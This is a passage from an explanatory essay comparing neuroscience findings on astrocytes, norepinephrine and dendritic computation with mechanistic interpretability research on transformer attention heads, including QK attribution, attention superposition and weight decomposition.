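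A companion study, *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025), found that a similar pathway is involved in behaviour. The researchers held larval zebrafish in place with their tails free and projected moving stripes beneath them. At first the stripes moved in response to the fish's swimming, as though the fish were moving forward. When the researchers switched this feedback off, the fish swam harder for a while and then gave up for tens of seconds.

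Norepinephrine neurons drive both reactions, but by different routes. Blocking β receptors, another type of norepinephrine receptor, reduced the initial burst of effort. Blocking α1 receptors did not affect the burst but made the fish less likely to give up. Giving up depends on astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes. Chen and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor and saw ATP levels rise around these cells during futile swimming. ATP also rose when they activated the astroglia directly while blocking neural activity, which is good evidence that the ATP did not come from neurons. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made the fish more persistent.

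The last step differs between the two animals. In the mouse slices, adenosine weakens synapses through A1 receptors, whereas in the fish it acts mainly through A2B receptors and activates neurons that suppress swimming. Norepinephrine does not always work through astrocytes, since the fish's early burst of effort apparently does not need them. Lefton and colleagues established their result for one effect at one kind of synapse, and they call for re-examining norepinephrine's other effects. According to WashU Medicine, their laboratory has begun checking whether existing drugs thought to act on neurons need astrocytes to work.

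An astrocyte's effect on a synapse, like an attention weight, changes how much a connection contributes. But norepinephrine is a much less precise control. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (Squires and Park, 2025) describes calcium rising at the same time in many hippocampal astrocytes when an animal runs, whereas an attention head computes a separate weight for every pair of positions. Astrocytes can also respond to activity at single synapses, so more precise control is possible, but the norepinephrine experiments do not demonstrate it.

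### A model of attention with astrocytes

Some theorists have proposed a closer connection. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, designed a network of neurons and astrocytes that approximates what an attention head does. If we leave out the division by √d, the head's output at position t is:

output(t) = [sum over s of exp(q(t) · k(s)) × v(s)] / [sum over s of exp(q(t) · k(s))]

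It is hard to see how a brain could compute this, since both sums need information from every token at once. The proposed network solves the problem by keeping two running totals. It uses neurons whose combined response, φ, has a convenient property:

φ(x) · φ(y) ≈ exp(x · y)

As each token arrives, the synapses between two layers of neurons store its value v(s) combined with φ(k(s)). The links from the neurons to the astrocyte store φ(k(s)) alone. When the network later receives a query, the neurons respond with φ(q(t)). Passing this response through the synapses gives the numerator of the fraction, and passing it through the astrocyte's links gives the denominator. The astrocyte then divides the strength of every synapse by the denominator.

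The three positions from the first section have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the astrocyte would supply their total, 11.1. Dividing 7.4 by 11.1 gives the first position its weight of 0.67.

In this network the astrocyte divides everything by the same number, so it does not favour one position over another. The neurons and their synapses compare the query with the keys. *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a later model in which astrocytes control how strongly each stored pattern contributes, and competition between the patterns settles at the softmax weights.

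These models show that a network with astrocytes could compute attention, but they are far from showing that any brain does. Kozachkov and colleagues call their proposal a hypothesis and also derive a version that needs no astrocytes. They chose φ to reproduce the exponential in softmax. Their network also needs a new astrocyte response for every token, while the norepinephrine effects in mice and fish took seconds to develop. In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) suggest a different arrangement in which the branches of neurons compare queries with keys and inhibitory neurons do the normalising.

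### Why attribution graphs held attention fixed

In transformers, we know that the QK circuit computes the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues still froze the attention patterns in their attribution graphs so that the effects of different features would add up.

An attention head multiplies the attention weight on a position by the value it copies from there, and the same feature can affect both. Suppose a feature of strength a produces an attention weight of 0.1a and a value of 2a. The head's output is then 0.2a², so doubling the feature quadruples the output. If the attention weight stays at its recorded level, doubling the feature only doubles the output, so a graph can show this as one edge with a fixed weight.

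As a result, the graphs could not show why a head attended to particular tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues write that this made them "essentially useless" on many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which is correct but easy to guess from the text. It did not show the more interesting part, which is how the model found "Sally" among all the other words.

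The old account of norepinephrine had a similar gap. It was right about the receptor and the change in the sending neuron, but it left out the cell in between. This gap was harder to find, because neuroscientists did not know they had left anything out and needed new genetic tools to discover it. Ameisen and colleagues described the omission in the paper that introduced the method, and Anthropic published a first remedy four months later.

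### Expanding the score

The remedy, from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, is called QK attribution. It starts from the attention score, q(t) · k(s) / √d. If x is the residual stream, we can combine the two learned matrices that produce the query and the key into one, W, and write:

score(t, s) = x(t) · W x(s) / √d

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes each residual stream vector as a sum of features, a constant vector b (the bias) and the reconstruction error e:

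x(t) = (sum over i of aᵢ fᵢ) + b + e(t)

x(s) = (sum over j of cⱼ fⱼ) + b + e(s)

The f's are the directions of the features, and aᵢ and cⱼ are their strengths at the two positions. Substituting both lines into the score and multiplying out gives:

score(t, s) = [(sum over i and j of aᵢ cⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ)) + terms with b + terms with e] / √d

Each term in the large sum pairs a query-side feature with a key-side feature. The value fᵢ · W fⱼ depends only on the head and the two features, and indicates whether the head treats them as a match. A pair contributes only when both features are active, and its contribution can be negative. If the model normalises the residual stream first, the researchers apply the recorded rescaling to the features before the calculation.

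Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The model correctly continues with "Sue". To see how the sum works, suppose the final "Mary" has a "Mary" feature and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, both of strength 2, and the earlier "Sue" has a "token after Mary" feature of strength 3 and an "aunt or uncle" feature of strength 2. If the head assigns 0.5 to each matching pair and zero to the other combinations, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2. With 0.6 from bias terms and −0.4 from error terms, the total is 5.2 before dividing by √d.

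These numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern. The two pairs contributed independently, and the cross terms added little. The constant on the query side also interacted with general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to read from names whatever the context. No single feature therefore explains where such a head attends.

With 200 active features at each position, a single attention score in one head involves 40,000 feature pairs, so researchers usually inspect only the largest ones. Others have looked for more compact descriptions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of queries and keys into a few readable components. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) expresses a head's behaviour as rules about which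 pairs of features in the text make an output feature more or less likely.

Knowing why a head read from a position is useful only if the head did something relevant with the information there. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge between two features in the graph. They multiply the strengths of the two features by the attention weight and by a measure of how well the head's OV circuit converts the first feature into the second.

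This would be hard to do with the original graphs, whose edges can pass through long chains of heads. If each layer had ten heads and a signal could also bypass them, there would be 11⁵, or 161,051, routes across five layers. The researchers avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer. This gives up the transcoders' linear treatment of MLPs, and edges through MLPs may describe the model's behavior only on the particular prompt.

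### How the model finds Aunt Sally

QK attribution divides the "Aunt Sally" completion into two steps. First, attention heads move information from "Aunt" to the token "Sally" just after it. These heads match first-name features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. As a result, "Sally" acquires features that mark it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

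Later, at the second "Aunt", the model has to retrieve "Sally". Some of the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names of any kind, and also specifically to names of aunts and uncles. Here the model uses the meaning of the words as well as their order. This behaviour, called induction, is usually described as finding an earlier copy of the current token and repeating whatever came next, which describes the result well enough but leaves out the role of meaning.

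To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to the connection, between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. The researchers needed so many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

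Restricting the intervention to attention scores makes it a much better test than ordinary ablation. If the researchers had removed the features from "Sally" entirely, they would also have changed the information available for copying, and either change could have altered the answer. Lefton and colleagues faced the same problem with drugs that blocked a receptor on both neurons and astrocytes. They deleted the receptor from one cell type to separate the two routes by which the chemical could act, much as this intervention separates a feature's effect on attention from its role in the copied information.

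The same approach supported an earlier guess about antonyms. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". The connection from "small" to "large" runs through a limited group of heads. Where these heads attend depends partly on query-side features for "opposite". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model offered words close to "petit" instead.

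### Choosing an answer, and checking one

The other example that attribution graphs could not explain was a multiple-choice question. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph linked the B in the question to the B in the answer, but it did not show how the model identified B as the correct option.

Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible were reading from positions with "correct answer" features. The query-side bias gave the heads a general tendency to do this, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers then suppressed these features around option B on the key side, and in further tests added them to option A or option C. The results supported their explanation.

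This leaves open how the model works out which option should get the "correct answer" features. In the graph, those features appear to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace the process further. Explaining attention is of limited help when a separate problem, here the error nodes, hides the next step.

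The mechanism cannot work when the options come before the question, because the model does not yet know the question when it first reads the options and so cannot mark one as correct. *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, tested Llama 3 models with the question and options in both orders. It concludes that such features cannot account for the ability as a whole, although models may use them in some cases. The post acknowledges that its analysis covered only one model family and a selected set of heads. Its conclusion is compatible with the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the question came first, but the interventions on that prompt should not be taken as a general explanation of multiple-choice answering.

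A simpler question gives the best evidence that an analysis with frozen attention can miss the central step of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

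In both cases the graph traced the answer back to fairly similar features on the word "banana", which didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the information. The researchers call the heads that carried it when the colour was yellow concordance heads, and those that carried it when the colour was red discordance heads. The match between "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and "red" did the opposite. Much of the checking of whether the statement was true therefore happened in the QK circuits, which the original graphs treated as given.

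The researchers checked this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of those heads. The concordance heads read less from "banana", the discordance heads read more from it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one head could also reverse the answer.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, the heads compared the 5 with features for numbers five apart. The model seems to have checked a property that the right answer should have, and as with the banana, there was no clear sign that it had worked out the sum first.

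Kamath and colleagues describe these case studies as first attempts. The names they give heads describe only what those heads did on the prompts in the study. A head may do something else on other text, which is one reason Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built *HeadVis*, a tool for examining heads across many examples.

### What the scores leave out

QK attribution explains scores, but the model uses weights, and softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores. Suppose again that three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which gives the first a weight of 0.67. If the second score falls from 1 to −1, the first position's weight rises to 0.84, even though its own list of feature pairs hasn't changed. QK attribution leaves out the division in softmax, which Kozachkov and colleagues assigned to the astrocyte in their model.

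A large term can also have no effect on the attention pattern. For example, adding 5 to the score of every position changes nothing, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Leaving normalisation aside, the interaction between a query feature and the key-side bias is such a term, since the bias is the same at every position. A researcher who ranked the terms for one position by size could still rank it first.

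Position is a separate problem because many models use rotary embeddings, which alter queries and keys according to where they occur in the text. The attention score then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their features. In a passage with several titles and names, attention from "Sally" should go to the "Aunt" directly before it, and the feature pairs alone may not explain why it goes there rather than to another title. Kamath and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

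They also have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter. A head may attend to one position because something lowered the score of another that would otherwise have scored higher. The negative terms are available, but a researcher has to know which of the ignored positions to inspect, and a long prompt may contain thousands. When a suitable pair exists, comparing two prompts that differ by one word, as with the yellow and red bananas, makes the search much easier.

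## Attention computations that span several heads or share one

The neuron doctrine held that nerve cells are separate and that each is a unit of function. Attention heads are separate by design. Each has its own attention pattern, so everything it copies from one position gets the same weight. Whether a head is also a unit of function depends on training, which rewards only the final prediction. Because a layer adds the outputs of its heads, training can spread one computation across several heads or put several computations in one head. QK attribution might correctly describe what one head did on one prompt and still be a poor guide to the computation.

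### A toy model and its correction

Researchers at Anthropic suspected that heads might behave as neurons seem to in superposition. The hypothesis of attention superposition is that a layer carries out more attention computations than it has heads, by spreading each one over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a first demonstration in small one-layer transformers. The training data were random tokens, except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the next token is C". Two such rules might be:

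0 … 1 → 4

0 … 2 → 5

A single head cannot implement both rules. It can attend from the 1 or the 2 back to the 0, but its OV circuit receives only the 0, so it writes the same output in both cases. When the data contained more conflicting rules than the model had heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers warned that studying one head in isolation could mislead.

But they had not worked out the model's algorithm, and two months later they published a correction in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Two heads can follow many of these rules perfectly. The first is in effect a copying head, which attends to the current token and promotes whatever would come next if a 0 had appeared. The second is a negative copying head. If there is a 0, it attends to the 0 and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite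 of the first head's output.

Suppose the current token is 1 and the first head adds 6 to the score for 4. If a 0 appeared earlier, the second head adds nothing and the model predicts 4. Otherwise the second head subtracts 6, and the model has no preference.

The original argument was that each rule needed its own lookup, and the model had too few heads for that. But the rules all share one condition, whether a 0 has appeared, and two heads can check it and apply the result to a whole table of predictions. The researchers wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description. A computation can look hidden because nobody has thought of the right algorithm, so a failure to explain some heads is weak evidence that they hold more computations than they should have room for.

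The warning about single heads still holds after the correction. In the two-head solution, the first head promotes 4 after every 1, and a researcher who looked only at that head would get the rule wrong. Trained models were even messier, because they divided the rules between the heads instead of giving each head a distinct role. A computation can therefore span heads without superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues use "superposition" only when a layer spreads computations across a smaller number of heads.

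A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) came closer to the original idea. The researchers invented five attention heads with sparse random weights and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two. The model arranged the five in a geometric pattern much like the one that concepts form in superposition, although this tended not to happen when the OV circuits were dense. The model received the five attention patterns, a large part of the solution, and only had to learn how to mix them. The experiment shows that two heads can approximate five, but not that language models learn to do this.

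### Evidence from language models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a variant of the transcoder whose features can read at one position and write at another. Each feature moves between positions using its own learned, weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns.

They compared this with a version that had to move each feature using a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The restricted version is a special case of the flexible one, so it was unlikely to do better, but the size of the gap suggests that many computations span heads. The researchers treated the result as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

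They also found signs of sharing across layers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Some of that reduction may come from features that stay in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, rather than from shared attention computations. Such a feature can appear in both sets of values, but the joint SAE has to represent it only once.

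These results are statistical, and nobody has yet traced a clear case. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but clear from several together.

### One head with three jobs

The evidence that one head can perform several functions is more direct. Luger and colleagues found it by examining Claude 3.5 Haiku with their tool HeadVis, which shows a head's attention patterns on many examples and calculates QK attributions for any pair of positions.

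One head in an early layer was already known to help measure line width by attending from one newline to an earlier one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the two tokens of a year and the parts of long words. The model's tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", for example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

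To check that the behaviours were distinct, the researchers took the head's queries, keys and outputs from strong examples and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. Each set separated into clusters matching the three behaviours. Few examples in the wider sample fell outside them.

It would be too broad to say that the head joins the two halves of any split year. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and QK attributions had shown no sign of a cut-off, and the researchers do not explain it. Each attribution can be right about its own prompt without revealing the rule that covers all the prompts.

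A head like this need not involve superposition, because it can write a different vector for each job, and later layers can then distinguish the jobs from that head alone. An MLP neuron writes the same vector whichever of its meanings applies, so later layers need other neurons to tell the meanings apart. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head writes a different vector for each job. The difference between heads and MLP neurons also limits comparisons with mixed-selectivity neurons in the brain, which each send out roughly one signal, as an MLP neuron does. A head is more like a bundle of neurons that must all follow the same attention pattern.

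Some heads that appear to have many jobs may have one general job. One of the heads that find the correct option in multiple-choice questions also helps the model classify sentiment and continue a dialogue between two speakers. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters. In the cases the researchers examined, the head copied content that the model had marked as relevant, when the model was about to produce matching content.

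The features that mark relevance differ from case to case and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is doing the same thing in every case. They are not fully convinced, because they lack a description precise enough to test on new text. If they are right, the earlier account of this head as one that selects answers was correct but much too narrow.

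### A head whose role the tokens do not show

Another head, in the middle layers, attends mostly between names of places, people and teams. Oddly, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In test sentences the researchers wrote, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

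They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Picking a city at random would have found the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

The head does this through its QK circuit. The vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 before the query and key matrices are applied and −0.47 afterwards. For cities in other countries, the similarity afterwards is 0.01. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and softmax gives more weight to the rest, so the head does not need to recognise the foreign city. If the four domestic cities each scored −3 and the foreign one scored 0, the foreign city would receive 83 per cent of the attention given to the five.

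Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. But when they returned to ordinary text, many examples did not obviously fit. In one, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, which nothing about the word "a" explains.

QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from a pair of features, one for Ivory Coast at the word "Ivory" and one for Zambia at the word "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". Someone who saw only the tokens and the attention pattern could not have known that the later head was reading those features.

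The researchers tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, "Lusaka". The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head suppresses attention within a set. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something more specific about Ivory Coast must matter too. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

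### When other heads compensate

Another difficulty is that disabling a head to study it may change what other heads do. Kamath and colleagues ran into this with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. When they froze the other heads, the number of heads they had to intervene on fell by more than half.

Freezing the other heads reduced the number the researchers needed to intervene on, so at least some of those heads must have changed their behaviour in response to the intervention when they were not frozen. If they had been carrying "Sally" forward all along as spare copies, they would have kept doing so while frozen, and the researchers would have needed to intervene on just as many heads. The heads could change their behaviour because the researchers had hidden the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only from the heads they targeted, so every other head could still use those features to find "Sally".

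Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot affect one another, so any response to silencing one must come from later layers. A later head might find "Sally" because the earlier ones did not, or it might stop suppressing a word that earlier heads had been promoting. Suppose one head adds 6 to the score for "Sally" and a later head, which suppresses names the model is already about to repeat, subtracts 4. The total is 2. Silencing the first head leaves the second with nothing to suppress, so the total is 0 and the first head appears to have contributed 2. If the second head is frozen at −4, silencing the first lowers the total from 2 to −4, which reveals the first head's full contribution of 6.

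Both numbers are correct. The first is the effect of removing the head, and the second is what the head contributed on that prompt. Counting how many heads one must disable to change an answer therefore exaggerates how many normally produce it. Brains also compensate for damage, as in the zebra finches that recovered their song, but they need time to do so. A language model compensates within a single forward pass, with no change to its parameters.

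### Smaller units in place of heads

One response to these problems is to replace the heads with simpler units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a substitute for each attention layer, with far more units than the original has heads. Each unit writes in only one direction, and only the most active units at each token contribute to the output. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replaced the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

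A language model scored how easy the units were to interpret. In 24 comparisons with SAE features from the same layers of Pythia, the units scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the units drew on several of the original heads. One unit, which repeats the word "you" when the context suggests it, drew almost equally on two heads in the same layer.

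Some units worked together in ways that are easy to follow. When Llama calculated 36 + 62, three units carried information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

The method is better at separating what heads copy than at explaining where they attend. Quality fell when each unit had its own simple QK circuit, so He and colleagues let groups of 64 or 128 units share a QK circuit as complex as an ordinary head's. Jermyn and colleagues also had trouble rebuilding attention patterns, in their case from one-dimensional query and key features. About a thousand induction features produced nearly all of their reconstruction, which still matched the original patterns poorly.

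Luger and colleagues object that limiting each unit to one output direction breaks up a broad behaviour, such as copying whatever came next, into many narrow ones. The units in Pythia fit this criticism, since they include separate ones for repeating last names, abbreviations and Italian words. The substitute layers also tended to make errors on the same tokens as SAEs trained on the same layer, and in similar directions, so the two methods may be missing some of the same information.

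Lee and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is to find the part of a head's queries and keys that represents a chosen feature. They collect pairs in which the query q and the key k match on that feature and pairs in which they do not, while keeping other things the same. For each pair they form q kᵀ, a table of every entry in the query multiplied by every entry in the key. They then subtract one average from the other:

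ΔC = (average of q kᵀ over matching pairs) − (average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs)

Suppose each query and key has two entries. The first is +1 or −1 and represents the feature, and the second represents something unrelated. The product of the first entries is always 1 in matching pairs and −1 in the others, so the top-left entry of ΔC is 2. Each other entry has the same average in both sets, so it cancels. The rank of ΔC, or its number of independent directions, is the number of dimensions the feature occupies, which here is one.

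The researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, occupied one dimension. Swapping these components between a fruit and an animal moved much, but not all, of the attention. Other prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box contained one of them. Some heads located the box partly by the object's place in the order, which took 2 or 3 dimensions, and partly by its identity, which took 9 or 10. Changing both moved most of the attention. Queries and keys in this model have 128 dimensions, so a small part of the space accounted for most of this attention.

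A researcher has to choose a feature before using this method, which is a serious limitation when the aim is to find computation that researchers have missed. The method could measure how the HeadVis head handles years, but only after someone had thought to look for them. It can also fail when a head has too few dimensions for everything it represents. In a toy model of this case, two variables shared dimensions and the method no longer recovered their true sizes. Superposition can therefore occur within a head as well as across heads.

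### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights and does not need to assume that heads or neurons are the right units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A layer's query matrix stacks the queries of all its heads, so a single piece can affect several heads. Training favours pieces that are mostly unnecessary on any given input.

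Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer model into about 10,000 working pieces, of which 205 are needed at an average token position. In the second layer, which they studied most closely, none of the 15 query pieces or 48 key pieces lay entirely within one of the six heads. This is weak evidence by itself, because the method doesn't favor pieces that stay within one head, but an ablation gave stronger evidence.

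One of the six heads directs about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and most researchers would call it the previous-token head. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing other query pieces had no distinguishable effect. Much of the layer therefore shares a mechanism for attending to nearby tokens, although the heads seem to copy somewhat different information from those tokens. Other computations involve fewer heads. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems", which leads the model to attend back to "it" or "there", works almost entirely through two heads.

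The decomposition is an approximation. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With the unneeded pieces removed or weakened, the loss rose to between 2.84 and 3.02, which the original had reached after 8 to 27 per cent of its training. The decomposition also doesn't meet its own standard, which is that the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. After a 20-step search for damaging combinations, the model's predictions had diverged from the original's by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. The decomposition is therefore far from completely robust, though Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

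In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai adapted the approach to larger models. They learn a set of activation features and a set of weight pieces together, pairing each piece with one feature that determines when the piece is active. Bushnaq and colleagues judge pieces by the model's final output, but Cao and colleagues train them to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, which gives a more direct training signal in a deep model.

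To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They tested one weight matrix in each of three models:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
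| Transcoder treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |

The older method scored no better than guessing on Gemma and close to guessing on Qwen. Cao and colleagues ran that comparison themselves. The older method's developers had found its pieces about as interpretable as transcoder features in their small model, so the poor scores suggest a problem with scale. In Qwen, where the matrix came from an attention layer, Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces most closely linked to a chosen feature. The effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

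Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small and looked for a circuit that other researchers had described. Given "Anna and Paul were cooking, and Paul passed a spoon to", the model should answer "Anna". In the known circuit, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads use this to avoid choosing it. Cao and colleagues found pieces for these steps inside the known heads, although they had not used labels from the circuit in training. Removing one pair of query and key pieces greatly reduced a head's attention to the repeated name.

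In this circuit, then, the heads turned out to be reasonable units, and the decomposition added detail about what happens inside them. Some of that detail is still too coarse. For example, one piece represents "the token after a name", but the circuit has to know which name. Cao and colleagues also dropped the training objective that makes unneeded pieces removable in many combinations, because it did not consistently help. Their pieces are easier to interpret in large models, but it is less certain that the ones they treat as inactive have no effect.

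## Computation inside the unit: dendrites and interactions between features

The neuron doctrine made the nerve cell the basic unit of the nervous system, and the point-neuron model reduced that cell to a sum of its inputs passed through a single response curve. Neuroscientists have since found much computation inside the cell, mostly in its dendrites, where inputs can strengthen or cancel one another before they reach the cell body. Interpretability researchers make a similar simplification when they add up the effects of separate features, and the total is wrong if the features change one another's effects.

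### Spikes in human dendrites

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, brief electrical pulses that start near the cell body and travel down the axon. Dendrites can also produce spikes. Many of these depend on the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only when the transmitter glutamate is present and the voltage across the nearby membrane has already risen. A few synapses active together on one branch can therefore produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects. If the same synapses were on different branches, their effects might simply add up. Some branches are also sensitive to the order of their inputs. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* describes branches that respond especially strongly when neighbouring synapses are activated in sequence from the tip towards the cell body.

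With spikes of this kind, more input produces more output. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) reported a kind for which more input produces less output, in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. They used slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. In each neuron they placed one electrode in the cell body and another in the main dendrite, then injected current into the dendrite. This set off spikes that a calcium-channel blocker stopped but a sodium-channel blocker did not.

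The spikes were largest when the current only just reached the threshold, and they shrank as it increased. Gidon and colleagues fitted a curve to 12 dendrites. With I for the current and T for the threshold current, it gives:

size relative to the size at threshold = exp(−(I − T) / 0.39T)

A current 20 per cent above the threshold would produce a spike 60 per cent as large as one at the threshold, and a current twice the threshold would produce one 8 per cent as large. But spikes at the cell body stayed the same size however strong the current was.

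A dendritic spike affects other neurons only if it changes what the cell sends down its axon. In 17 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body, and in the other 20 they stayed in the dendrite. Among 12 cells whose repeated dendritic spikes triggered spikes at the cell body, 4 sent fewer spikes when the current into the dendrite grew stronger. The shrinking of these dendritic spikes is well documented, but the evidence that it lowers a neuron's output comes from those four cells.

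### XOR in one simulated neuron

A point neuron cannot compute XOR (exactly one of two inputs on) from the inputs alone. Suppose the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the neuron fires when their total exceeds a threshold θ. It must stay silent with no input, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on. A unit can compute XOR if its response falls again at high input. If each input alone brings the human dendrite to its threshold, both together bring it to twice the threshold, where the spike nearly disappears.

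Gidon and colleagues demonstrated this in a computer model of a human neuron. They gave it two input pathways, each with 25 excitatory synapses on the same part of the dendrite. Either pathway alone set off a large dendritic spike, but both together produced only a weak one. Adding inhibitory synapses restored the large spike, because inhibition reduced the total input towards the level the dendrite responds to best.

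The XOR result comes from a simulation. In the recordings, the experimenters injected current through an electrode rather than activating two sets of synapses. They also built the shrinking response into the model, so the simulation shows what the recordings imply but does not provide independent confirmation. *Local processors*, an October 2026 review, describes the human spike as capable of implementing XOR within a single branch, which is easy to mistake for an experimental observation. Matthew Larkum, the senior researcher on the 2020 study, told reporters that information was missing about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active, according to ECN Berlin.

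*Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (Li, Sun and Zang, November 2026) examined what kind of input the computation needs. The study is also a simulation and uses the 2020 model of the dendritic spike. Each synapse received its own random train of inputs, as it might in a working brain. The simulated neuron fired when one pathway was active. Two active pathways held the dendrite's voltage so high that it could no longer produce separate spikes, which is called depolarisation block. The high voltage spread to the cell body and stopped it from firing too.

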